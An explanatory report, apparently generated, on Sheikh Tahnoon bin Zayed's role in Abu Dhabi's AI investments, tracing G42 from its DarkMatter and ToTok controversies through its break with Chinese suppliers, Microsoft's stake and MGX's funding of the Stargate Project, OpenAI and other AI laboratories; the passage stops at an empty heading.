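# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, MGX and the Emirati capital behind Stargate UAE

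## Sheikh Tahnoon, Peng Xiao and the origins of G42, to 2022

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, a capacity roughly equal to the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The official launch announcement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 22 May 2025), also lists Nvidia as the chip supplier, Cisco for networking and the Japanese investor SoftBank as a partner, and gives 2026 as the expected start for the first 200 megawatts. The cluster is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, a ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

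The Stargate Project is separate from Stargate UAE. OpenAI announced it in January 2025, four months before the Emirati launch, with a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States. The names are easy to confuse because OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are involved in both. The Abu Dhabi technology investment firm MGX was one of the American venture's first four equity funders, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both MGX and G42.

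### Tahnoon's offices and the money he oversees

Tahnoon, born in December 1968, is a son of the UAE's first president, Sheikh Zayed, and a younger brother of the current one, Sheikh Mohamed. He gained real power fairly late. In the late 1990s he started a holding company, Royal Group, which later paid for Hydra, a 32-processor chess computer that beat grandmasters in the mid-2000s. Tahnoon and Hydra played in online tournaments as a human-computer team. *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a January 2025 Wired profile by a reporter who lived in Abu Dhabi between 2008 and 2011, describes him from memory as a dilettante with no serious role in government in those years.

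That changed in 2013, when he became deputy national security adviser. In February 2016 he became national security adviser, which put him in charge of Emirati intelligence. In March 2023 his brother, the president, made him a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He held both offices in June 2026, when he led the Investment Affairs Council in a review of the emirate's largest state funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026).

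His chairmanships are harder to track because they change and many published lists are out of date. Two of the most important are at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's biggest sovereign fund, and MGX. Al-Ittihad's *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد* (2026) covers a board meeting he chaired at ADIA, and Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) covers one at MGX. The latest list of the others is in Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (July 2026).

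| Body | What it is | Latest record of Tahnoon as chair |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | State fund | Al-Ittihad, November 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | State body for AI policy in the emirate | Outlook India, July 2026 |
| MGX | Investment firm launched in 2024; the state fund Mubadala and G42 were founding partners | Al Bayan, October 2026 |
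| International Holding Company | Listed company; chair since April 2020 | Outlook India, July 2026 |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Listed company, the UAE's largest lender | Outlook India, July 2026 |
| G42 | Private company with state and foreign investors | Outlook India, July 2026 |
| Royal Group | His own holding company, with more than 60 businesses | Outlook India, July 2026 |

Tahnoon no longer has ADQ, a state holding company active in energy, food, healthcare and logistics, although the July list still includes it. On 30 January 2026, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) reported that the emirate was folding ADQ into L'imad, a new state investor under the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, who is Tahnoon's nephew. The list could contain other errors, so it is likely but not confirmed that Tahnoon chairs the bank and the AI council as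 of December 2026.

Press accounts put the assets he oversees at between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. These figures don't estimate his personal wealth, although the word "fortune" in a headline can suggest that they do. Wired took its $1.5 trillion from Bloomberg, which had described assets that he oversees. Most of the money is the state's: Gulf Business' *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* puts the total at more than $1.4 trillion, including $1 trillion for ADIA alone. As chairman he has great power over where that money goes, but it belongs to the emirate. TIME's word "steward" describes his role better. The totals also date from before the ADQ transfer. Subtracting ADQ's $263 billion from $1.5 trillion leaves about $1.24 trillion, ignoring any growth since.

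Royal Group is the part of Sheikh Tahnoon's portfolio that is plausibly his own, but even there family business and state are hard to separate. The best example is DarkMatter, the security company that G42's chief executive came from.

### DarkMatter and Peng Xiao

DarkMatter inherited its surveillance work from Project Raven, a secret programme the UAE set up in 2008 under a contract with Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, approved of the arrangement, whose stated purpose was to help fight terrorism. Around 2014 the American contractor CyberPoint took over management and recruited dozens of former US intelligence operatives with tax-free salaries and housing stipends. Within two years the Emiratis moved the programme to DarkMatter, in offices two floors away from their equivalent of the NSA.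 The Americans could join DarkMatter or leave.

Those who stayed tracked journalists, dissidents and others the state regarded as enemies, according to Wired. In 2016 they used a child's baby monitor to listen to the family of Ahmed Mansoor, a blogger who had called for democratic reform. DarkMatter also planned to install interception probes in public places across the country that could read, alter and divert traffic on nearby mobile networks, according to Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher the company was trying to hire. Some of the people under surveillance were American. Lori Stroud, a former NSA employee, told Reuters about it in 2019, and US prosecutors later charged several of the programme's former NSA staff. The State Department also fined former American employees for breaking arms export law, according to a January 2024 letter from the House Select Committee on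 the Chinese Communist Party to the US commerce secretary.

Tahnoon was in charge of UAE intelligence from 2016, so this work fell within his area of responsibility. The evidence linking him to DarkMatter's ownership is weaker. Wired called the company effectively state-owned and in the same account reported "signs" that Royal Group ultimately controlled it. Both could be true in Abu Dhabi, but these signs don't establish who held the shares. In public, DarkMatter presented itself as a future technology leader for the Middle East.

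Peng Xiao was born in China, studied in Hawaii in the 1990s and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a US maker of business software. He was also MicroStrategy's chief information officer and led its product research and development, according to his official biography at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. In 2015 he moved to the UAE to head DarkMatter's artificial intelligence division, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American...*, a summary by the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva of a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026. He later gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship.

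For years Xiao ran a DarkMatter subsidiary called Pegasus (no relation to the Israeli spyware). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, citing the news site The Wire China, wrote in a letter that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary with Xiao as executive director. He was a senior figure in a company that had a hacking team, but the business he ran there was data and AI, and neither the summary of the Journal's investigation nor the committee's letter places him in Project Raven.

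### ToTok

G42's first public controversy was over ToTok, a messaging app that offered free video calls and text chat in a country that blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. Millions of people downloaded it within months. In *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool*, published in The New York Times on 22 December 2019, Mazzetti, Perlroth and Bergman (2019) reported that the Emirati government was using the app to try to track its users' conversations, movements and relationships. They relied on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on the newspaper's own investigation. They also linked the app's publisher, Breej Holding, to DarkMatter, as Fortune (2019) noted the next day. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores.

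The alleged method needed no hacking, because users agreed to give the app access to their microphone, pictures, location and other data, much as they would with any calling app. Bill Marczak, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studied ToTok, said that people were in essence installing the spyware themselves. This makes the allegation hard to test from outside, because harmless software and a surveillance tool could look identical on the phone. Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker who also examined the app, found that it "simply does what it claims to do", and in his next sentence wrote of "the genius of the whole mass surveillance operation" that it could represent. The allegation depends on who can read the data once it reaches the company, and the only public evidence on that point is the word of the anonymous officials.

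The evidence on ownership is firmer. Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* reported that Group 42, G42's full name, was ToTok's sole registered shareholder in the company register of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, the city's financial free zone. G42's only listed director was Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, whom Marczak identified as the public relations manager of Tahnoon's office. Marczak also found that Breej Holding's sole director was Tahnoon's adopted son and that ToTok Technology's was a Royal Group executive. The entries for ToTok and Breej disappeared from the online register after the first reports and returned when the AP reporter asked about them. A spokeswoman blamed a data migration.

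Giacomo Ziani, ToTok's co-creator, denied the spying allegation. He told the Associated Press that the app did not collect conversation data and that he knew nothing of the alleged ties to Tahnoon. He also said there was another substantial investor, whom he would not name. The Emirati authorities denied the allegation too, saying the country's laws "prohibit any kind of data breach and unlawful interception", as quoted in Arab News' *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool* (2019). G42 said it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever", and did not answer further questions. Royal Group gave the Associated Press no comment.

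G42's statement is hard to accept as worded, given where its chief executive had just worked. The company may have meant only that there was no corporate link, which the register entries do not disprove. Critics have also overstated Xiao's role. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes him as running the app, but the register shows only that the company he led held the shares.

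### When G42 began

Accounts of G42's founding differ by about a year. TIME and The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations UAE’s AI alliances expose it to geopolitical risk* date it to 2018. Nasha Niva, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that DarkMatter closed in 2019 and that Xiao then founded G42 on the basis of that company. The Associated Press consulted the company register and called G42 "new" at the turn of 2020, but did not print an incorporation date.

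G42 itself was probably founded in 2018. The later date seems to refer to its absorption of DarkMatter's people and businesses after the scandal. CSIS wrote that DarkMatter dissolved after 2019 and that G42 "reportedly" took in large parts of it, while Wired described a drawn-out process in which the pieces were renamed and ended up in other companies. As late as January 2024, however, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was still calling DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42, and it listed five Chinese companies with DarkMatter in their names.

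With Tahnoon's support, G42 grew quickly, eventually to 22,000 employees. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state-owned funds, was a key investor. In April 2021, while G42 was deepening its business with China, the US private equity firm Silver Lake invested about $800 million for a minority stake.

### Huawei and BGI

The pandemic led to G42's first big Chinese partnership, an agreement with the genomics company BGI to create one of the world's largest COVID-19 testing centres. A Chinese official spoke of a "historic and special era" between Beijing and Abu Dhabi, but American officials worried that genetic data could reach the Chinese state. In March 2023, well after the testing deal, the US Commerce Department put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List because of the risk that their work would contribute to government monitoring. American companies need a licence to supply foreign organisations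 on the list.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, was more deeply involved in G42's own systems. Wired reported that early in the generative AI boom, Huawei engineers moved freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites while designing large AI training centres. Wired also found that Presight AI, a G42 subsidiary, sold police forces around the world surveillance software that closely resembled systems used by Chinese law enforcement. G42 also held shares in Chinese technology firms, including ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

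G42's relationship with Huawei is not seriously disputed, since G42 later removed Huawei's equipment from its data centres. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made stronger allegations, which are contested. He wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military and intelligence services, and that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies supporting the Chinese military and human rights abuses. He cited documents the committee had reviewed but did not quote from them, and asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List. If he was right, American chips and software inside G42 could have reached those Chinese partners.

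Xiao had already faced similar allegations in November 2023, after The New York Times reported on G42's ties to China. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, wrote that Xiao told a business forum in Abu Dhabi he had not finished reading the story. He offered one concrete assurance, that "there is no data leakage" when G42 sent Arabic data to California for training on the supercomputers of its American partner Cerebras. This did not address Washington's worry about American technology going to China. He also told the forum, as The Circuit reported, that a vendor loses control of a product once customers have it and cannot be held accountable for how they use it.

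## G42's break with Chinese suppliers, 2023 and 2024

Washington had been pressuring G42 for months by the time Xiao faced that audience in Abu Dhabi. After the success of ChatGPT, the UAE wanted its own large AI systems and chose G42 to build them, which required Nvidia's chips. American officials feared the technology would reach China through G42. They discussed putting the company on the Entity List but decided to try persuasion first.

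In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, went to Abu Dhabi and told Tahnoon that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. When Tahnoon came to the United States in June, officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42 to confirm that it had broken with its Chinese partners. He agreed to the demands. He also told the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that AI was to be the foundation of the Emirati economy after oil.

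This sequence comes from Nasha Niva's summary of the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation, but older reporting supports parts of it. *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023) reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42 with Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023. American officials believed the company was hiding the extent of its work with China. Bloomberg (2024) mentioned a secret deal that G42 reached with the Biden administration in 2023. There is good evidence for a deal, but the audit requirement rests on the Journal's reporting.

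Estevez's demand gained force in August 2023, when Washington restricted exports of Nvidia chips to the Middle East, and no company using Huawei equipment would get access to them, according to Wired. That December Xiao said G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data centre equipment, Fortune (2023) reported. G42 also promised to remove the Huawei hardware already in its systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

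### Jonny Gannon in Abu Dhabi

After another trip to Abu Dhabi, Estevez concluded that G42 was keeping its commitments. Others in the administration doubted it, and the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment. Its director, William Burns, gave the job to Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades of service whose rank at headquarters was equivalent to a two-star general's. Gannon served as CIA station chief in Abu Dhabi under cover of a position at the US embassy.

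The public account of his mission comes from The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E.* (2026) and relies on that newspaper's sources. Several outlets retold it, but they all drew on the same article, so they don't independently confirm it. Some details, such as Gannon and Xiao discussing Greek philosophy and expensive alcohol, probably came from a small group of people with an interest in how the story is told.

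Burns introduced Gannon to Tahnoon as one of the Americans working on the release of hostages after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The two got on well, partly because they shared an interest in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. For more than six months, Gannon both collected intelligence on G42 and told Tahnoon what the company had to do to get American technology. Xiao promised that Americans could have access to G42's data centres and employees. When intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told him or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 got rid of $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to Nasha Niva.

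The retellings conflict on what the CIA found. Global Times' *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), a hostile commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, said that American spies intercepted communications and gathered information from G42 employees but confirmed nothing beyond ordinary business with China. It also named Cisco as the supplier of the replacement equipment. In Nasha Niva's summary, intelligence contradicted Xiao. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* likewise describes "quiet hints" about possible problems with G42's links to China. Global Times has an obvious reason to prefer a story of baseless suspicions, and its version leaves out the warnings. But the contradictions could have been fairly minor, such as leftover equipment or contracts that G42 had said were gone.

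Gannon's method also makes the result hard to interpret. When an inspector tells a company what he has found, the company can fix the problem or, if it is dishonest, hide it, and the two look the same from outside. This matters much more for contacts between people than for server racks, which someone can go and count.

Gannon also briefed Raimondo and Brett McGurk, the White House coordinator for the Middle East, which was not normal work for a station chief. Supporters of the Emirati deal on the National Security Council distrusted the CIA's analysts, so they called Gannon for his personal opinion and gave him messages to pass to Tahnoon. He was therefore assessing G42 while acting as a channel for officials who wanted the deal to succeed. Gannon retired in the summer of 2025, works in private intelligence and belongs to the US-UAE Business Council, according to his Middle East Institute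 biography. NDTV reports that he still travels to the UAE to connect American companies with Emirati officials. This is a reason to want a second assessment from someone else, though it doesn't show that his was wrong or that he expected such work at the time.

### The House committee's letter and G42's reply

Congress was also applying pressure. In a letter dated 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher asked Raimondo to consider adding G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. The 13 included G42's Shanghai investment company, Presight AI and G42's research arm, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence. If she decided against listing any of them, Gallagher wanted an explanation by 2 February.

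The committee's press summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as companies whose work with G42 exposed them to theft directed by the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft invested in G42 three months later, and OpenAI is due to be one of the operators of Stargate UAE.

Gallagher also wrote about G42's links to universities. In June 2023 G42 had signed a research partnership with Petuum, an AI company from Carnegie Mellon University in which the Chinese company Tencent was an early investor. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Xiao both held leadership posts at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which had relationships with Chinese universities under US export controls. Technology could have reached China through these links, but they don't show that any did. The House Select Committee on the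 Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether it had.

G42 replied on 11 January in its *Statement on the New York Times article*. The company "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government and its military-industrial complex, and described partnerships with Chinese companies as standard practice in the industry. It also claimed that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technologies had been to align fully with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies".

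The 2022 date is hard to believe. Estevez was still asking the Emirates to choose in spring 2023, and Xiao was still promising to phase out Huawei purchases that December. In 2022 G42 had launched 42XFund, a Shanghai-based technology investment fund with $10 billion, according to Enterprise, a Middle Eastern business news service. The term "advanced technologies" might not cover an investment fund, but it almost certainly covers Huawei servers in AI data centres. A charitable reading is that G42 adopted the strategy in 2022 and took about two years to carry it out.

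In February 2024 Xiao told Bloomberg, in *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024), that "all of our China investments that were previously made are already divested", so G42 no longer needed a physical presence in China. Gallagher said he was glad to see the company reduce its exposure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

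### Microsoft's investment

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake (Microsoft 2024). Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which made Microsoft its main supplier as well as a shareholder. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, publicly welcomed Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei (Fortune 2024).

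The security terms are in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The name is misleading, because the parties are Microsoft and G42. Microsoft consulted both governments in drafting it, and each company gives assurances to its own government, but Washington and Abu Dhabi had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology at that point. Microsoft executives described the main terms to Reuters in May 2024, in a story that ran as Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024):

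- G42 has to check the identity of customers using Microsoft's technology.
- G42 may not let Chinese firms use that technology to train AI models.
- Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which lets it pursue G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts.

The companies had not published the full text of the agreement. London arbitration is an advantage for Microsoft, because G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. But the agreement makes Microsoft responsible for policing a company that it partly owns and that buys its cloud services. Microsoft has good reasons to enforce the rules, since it could lose its export licences and its own technology in a leak, but it also has reasons to avoid a public fight. A fine also can't recover a stolen model. Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt model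 weights (the numbers that determine how an AI system responds) while the system was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access.

Those weights, along with advanced chips, were part of a second phase of the deal that needed Commerce Department approval. In June 2024 Tahnoon flew to Washington with Gannon on the royal family's private Boeing 787 to argue the Emirati case. American officials from both camps gathered at Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia, where Xiao gave a presentation on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He argued that its technology could soon threaten American leadership unless the United States worked with G42. The Americans began arguing with each other in front of the Emirati delegation, according to Nasha Niva's summary.

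Seven months later DeepSeek released a system that shocked Silicon Valley, so Xiao was right about the company's strength. His conclusion was less certain, because a strong Chinese competitor is a reason to expand American computing capacity but can also be a reason to guard the best chips more closely. The broader argument for the deal, as The Jerusalem Post summarised it, was that excluding the UAE would push it towards Beijing. Opponents replied that transferring advanced chips and AI systems to any country with commercial ties to China was risky, because the technology has military and intelligence uses.

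Congressional opponents tried to slow the second phase. On 10 July 2024, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor on the China committee, wrote to Sullivan to ask for a formal intelligence assessment before the partnership went further. They said that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to China-linked entities, some of which were working to evade US sanctions and export controls, without naming them. The same month, the UAE cancelled meetings between G42 and congressional staff, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Collaborates with U.S. Partners to Meet Global AI Standards*, which summarised Reuters.

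The Commerce Department approved a chip licence for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024, according to one of Axios' sources. Microsoft must deny access to the Chinese government, people working for any organisation headquartered in China, people physically in China, and anyone on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions. No one may use the site to train models for people from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In roughly 18 months, G42 had gone from possible blacklisting to a partnership with access to advanced American chips, although Microsoft ran the facility. The 2025 chip agreement widened that access.

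Tahnoon was still chairman of G42's board in July 2026. Smith is probably still a director, since The Jerusalem Post mentioned his appointment that month without reporting a departure, but this is not confirmed as of December 2026. One director from a minority shareholder can ask questions and see board papers, but he can't outvote the other directors. American ownership may grow, because Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

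### Lunate and the limits of an audit

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund. The fund held stakes in units of Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Tahnoon, G42's chairman, kept oversight of the Chinese holdings that G42 had given up, because Lunate is also in his network. Amwal Al Ghad's *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate takes over G42’s China fund* describes Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company, which he chairs. MEXC's *Lunate targets doubling of assets under new leadership* (2026) names its majority owner as Chimera Investment, which he oversees.

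Xiao's February statement may therefore have been accurate about G42 but misleading about the break. Moving the fund to a sister company did little to increase the risk of losing chips to China, because owning shares in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to an Abu Dhabi data centre. But if American officials wanted the people in charge of G42 to have no financial stake in Chinese technology, the move achieved almost nothing. Bloomberg wrote that it raised questions about the spirit of the 2023 deal. Enterprise noted that Pentagon officials also doubted G42's commitment to leaving China.

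The removal of Huawei equipment is the best-supported part of the break because audits work best on equipment. Inspectors can compare purchase records with the machines in the racks, trace network connections, check that Cisco hardware has replaced Huawei's, and repeat these checks a year later. However, the $150 million figure comes only from the Journal, and none of the retellings names an auditor or gives the audit's findings.

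Changes in ownership are harder to check. An auditor looking only at G42's books would correctly record that 42XFund had gone, but tracing where it went would require access to Lunate, Chimera and Royal Group, separate companies that the agreement may not have covered. Ties between people are harder still to check. Huawei engineers had helped design Abu Dhabi's AI training centres, and removing the company's servers doesn't remove what they learned there or end their friendships with G42 staff. The 2024 licence deals with people mainly through their location and current employer. Under the licence as Axios described it, a former Huawei engineer who had moved to an Emirati company would seem to be allowed in, unless another rule applied.

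US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. The Financial Times relied on two sources, and G42 had already denied any connection to China's military industry in a January 2024 statement. If the report is right, the transfer happened before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers. An inventory of G42's data centres in 2024 would not have revealed it, because knowledge can be transferred without moving hardware.

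## MGX's stakes in the Stargate Project, OpenAI and rival laboratories, 2024 to 2026

While G42 was negotiating for American chips, Abu Dhabi was setting up another company, MGX, to buy shares in the firms that use them. The emirate conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Tahnoon's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, then seven weeks old, announced the company on 11 March 2024, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Microsoft invested in G42 five weeks later.

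MGX's founding partners, Mubadala and G42, supplied most of its leadership. Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX* lists the first board: Tahnoon as chairman, Mubadala's chief executive Khaldoon Al Mubarak as vice-chair, the Abu Dhabi official Jassem Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao of G42, and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. Al Idrissi, who ran Mubadala's direct investments, became MGX's chief executive and still held the post in October 2026. Al Bayan reported that the other four attended that month's board meeting, along with the American lawyer Martin Edelman. Xiao therefore runs G42, a business partner of OpenAI, while helping to oversee a firm that owns shares in OpenAI and its competitors.

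The launch announcements give no ownership split between Mubadala and G42. MGX is often called a sovereign wealth fund. That was roughly right at the start but has become less accurate as MGX has taken in other investors' money.

### The $49 billion fund

On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had closed its first fund, MGX Fund I, with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. The fund's investors have promised to pay this money when its manager, an MGX company, chooses something to buy. The $49 billion is not the same as MGX's own capital, which came from its Abu Dhabi backers.

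The share of the $49 billion that came from outside Abu Dhabi is not public. Reddy reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad that MGX said its investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX gave no amounts for any region, and "the Gulf" includes Abu Dhabi. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) attributes the money to regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and large institutions. It seems to imply that nearly all of the money came from outsiders, which is probably an overstatement.

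In August 2025 MGX was considering raising up to $25 billion from third parties, with Mubadala and G42 remaining its main backers, according to DealStreetAsia's *Abu Dhabi's MGX could raise up to $25b for AI fund*. If MGX kept to that plan, third parties supplied at most about half of the fund. But MGX had not made a final decision, and the plan could easily have grown in the eleven months before the fund closed.

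Third-party money in MGX need not be foreign. Lunate, the firm that took over G42's China fund, considered investing up to $1 billion in MGX in 2025, according to The Circuit's *The Daily Circuit*. That investment would count as outside money in MGX's accounts, although it would come from within Tahnoon's network.

The fund also predates the publicity around it. ADGM's *MGX Fund ILP*, in the register of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, gives its date of establishment as 8 May 2024, two months after MGX's launch. By mid-2026 Fund I had invested in 14 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Khazna, the data centre company that G42 and Mubadala built up together. MGX paid for its Binance shares in World Liberty Financial's token USD1. Later investors therefore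 bought into a portfolio that MGX had already partly chosen.

Outside money increases the capital Tahnoon can direct without the emirate having to provide all of it, but the investors will eventually want their money back. Al Bayan reported that at the October 2026 meeting the board discussed using some existing investments to let investors cash out sooner than usual. Having pension funds among its investors will make it harder for MGX to hold stakes for decades, as a state fund can.

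### The Stargate Project

MGX first became widely known in January 2025 as one of the four initial equity funders of the Stargate Project, but it had a smaller role than the other three. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) named SoftBank and OpenAI as the lead partners, with SoftBank responsible for finances, OpenAI responsible for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. Oracle was also a technology partner, while MGX was only a funder.

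Reports conflict on how much MGX would invest in Stargate, even though they cite the same source. Data Center Dynamics, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would invest $19 billion each and that Oracle and MGX would add a combined $7 billion. An article from the Indian newspaper Mint, carried by Magzter, also cited The Information but put MGX's contribution alone at about $7 billion.

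OpenAI's $19 billion was to buy 40% of the venture. That implies total equity of $47.5 billion, of which $9.5 billion would have come from investors other than OpenAI and SoftBank. That would cover $7 billion from MGX and a smaller sum from Oracle, but the 40% figure was presumably rounded, so this estimate can't confirm those amounts. MGX's planned share was well below that of the lead partners. SoftBank was to raise part of the first $100 billion as debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

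There is no public record of MGX paying any of this money. Around six months after the announcement, neither Oracle nor MGX had made a concrete investment promise, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The partners had by then cut their immediate plans to one small data centre in Ohio. More than a year after the launch, the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, The Decoder reported, citing The Information. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who was responsible for what.

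The Stargate name stayed in use, which makes the joint venture's failure easy to miss. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites in September 2025, and SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* described the programme as a 10-gigawatt commitment running ahead of schedule. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, "as part of Stargate". These are separate contracts between companies under a shared brand. They don't show that the joint venture MGX agreed to fund ever began work, and it would be wrong to credit MGX with a share of every data centre that carries the name.

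The launch announcement alone still gave MGX, then ten months old, a place beside OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in President Trump's flagship AI project.

### OpenAI

MGX's investment in OpenAI itself is much better documented. TRENDS MENA reported that MGX joined the $6.6 billion round of October 2024, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. On 31 March 2026, MGX co-led a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) counts the 2026 purchase as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. If the 2024 round was the first purchase, MGX bought more shares four times between the two rounds.

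The rounds with published details are below. Each amount is the total from all investors, and MGX has not published its share of any round.

| Date | Company | Size of round | Valuation | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Participant |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Not given | Participant |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | Co-lead |
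| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Co-lead |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Participant |

MGX has not disclosed what percentage of OpenAI it owns, but published figures imply that it bought less than 1.4% of the company in the March 2026 funding round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. That leaves about $12 billion of the $122 billion for all other investors, including MGX, which is 1.4% of the $852 billion valuation.

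MGX's maximum possible stake is smaller still, because OpenAI raised over $3 billion of the round from individual investors through banks (OpenAI, 2026). That leaves less than $9 billion, or about 1.1% of the company, for MGX, its four co-leaders, Microsoft and 19 other named institutions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) described a tranche of about $10 billion that MGX was to co-lead with Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price. If those five had split the whole tranche evenly, each would have bought about 0.23% of OpenAI. MGX may have taken more than an even share, but its purchase was probably a few billion dollars at most.

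None of this puts an upper limit on MGX's total holding, because the earlier purchases could easily account for more of it. A billion dollars bought 0.64% of OpenAI at the October 2024 valuation and only 0.12% in March 2026. New share issues have since diluted the older shares, but an investor who spent the same amount in both rounds would still own much more from the first. The whole 2024 round was equal to 4.2% of the company, but MGX's total cannot be reliably calculated because no amounts are available for the four purchases in between.

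"Co-lead" is also a weaker term than it sounds. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms of a round, but SoftBank and five others shared the title in this round. Amazon and Nvidia, which were not co-leads, supplied almost two thirds of the money.

### Anthropic and xAI

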